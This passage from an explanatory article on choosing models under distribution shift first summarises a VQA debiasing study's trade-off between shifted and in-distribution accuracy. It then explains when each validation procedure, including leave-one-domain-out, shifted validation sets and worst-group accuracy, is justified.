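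Teney, Kafle and colleagues also tested a more realistic method, which trains a model to lower its score for the right answer when it sees the wrong picture. At a high strength, the method scored 55.4% on the whole shifted test, compared with 52.0% for the best published result, but its ID accuracy was 54.2%, down from the ordinary model's 64.7%. A lower strength scored 51.2% on the shifted test and 59.3% on ID data, and it did better than the high strength on the open questions in both tests. A developer choosing by the overall shifted score would have taken the high strength, whose lead came mainly from questions that are easy to guess.

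Researchers usually missed such losses because they measured in-distribution accuracy after retraining their models on the original, more balanced dataset. On that dataset, the high-strength method scored only 2.7 points below the ordinary model. Teney, Kafle and colleagues advise testing the same trained model on in-distribution and shifted data, and focusing on the open questions. For future benchmarks, they recommend shifts of several kinds and sizes, so that no single trick works on all of them.

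### When each procedure is justified

Training-domain validation is a reasonable default when the new data should resemble the old, or when the shift makes the task harder without changing which features are useful. It also makes sense when a developer has only two or three domains and needs them all for training. If several candidate models have in-distribution scores within sampling error of each other, the developer can use even a small shifted set to choose among them, with little loss of in-distribution accuracy.

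Leave-one-domain-out validation suits a developer who has many domains similar to those where the model will be used, and enough compute to train repeatedly. The models must also be able to learn the task with one domain left out. If every candidate scores near chance on the left-out domain, as could happen with Colored MNIST, the developer should not trust the ranking.

A separate shifted validation set makes sense if the developer can spare several domains, or has one that closely resembles where the model will be used. It is the better choice for picking a checkpoint or seed. The developer needs another domain for the final test, because the chosen model's score on the validation domains will be too high. A simulated shift is justified if its designers have reason to expect the same change when the model is used.

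When a company is about to install a model somewhere, labelled data from that place are the best guide to which model to choose, even though using them would be cheating in a benchmark for unfamiliar domains. The company should keep some of the examples for a final test, and may do better to train on others than to use them only for choosing a model.

Worst-group accuracy is justified when the groups' proportions may change, or when failure in any group is unacceptable. It requires reliable group labels and preferably several hundred examples from each group. Without group labels, worst-class accuracy is a good substitute if the weakest cases probably belong to a rare class. Guessed group labels need checking by hand, especially in the smallest groups, where a few mislabelled examples can change which model is selected.
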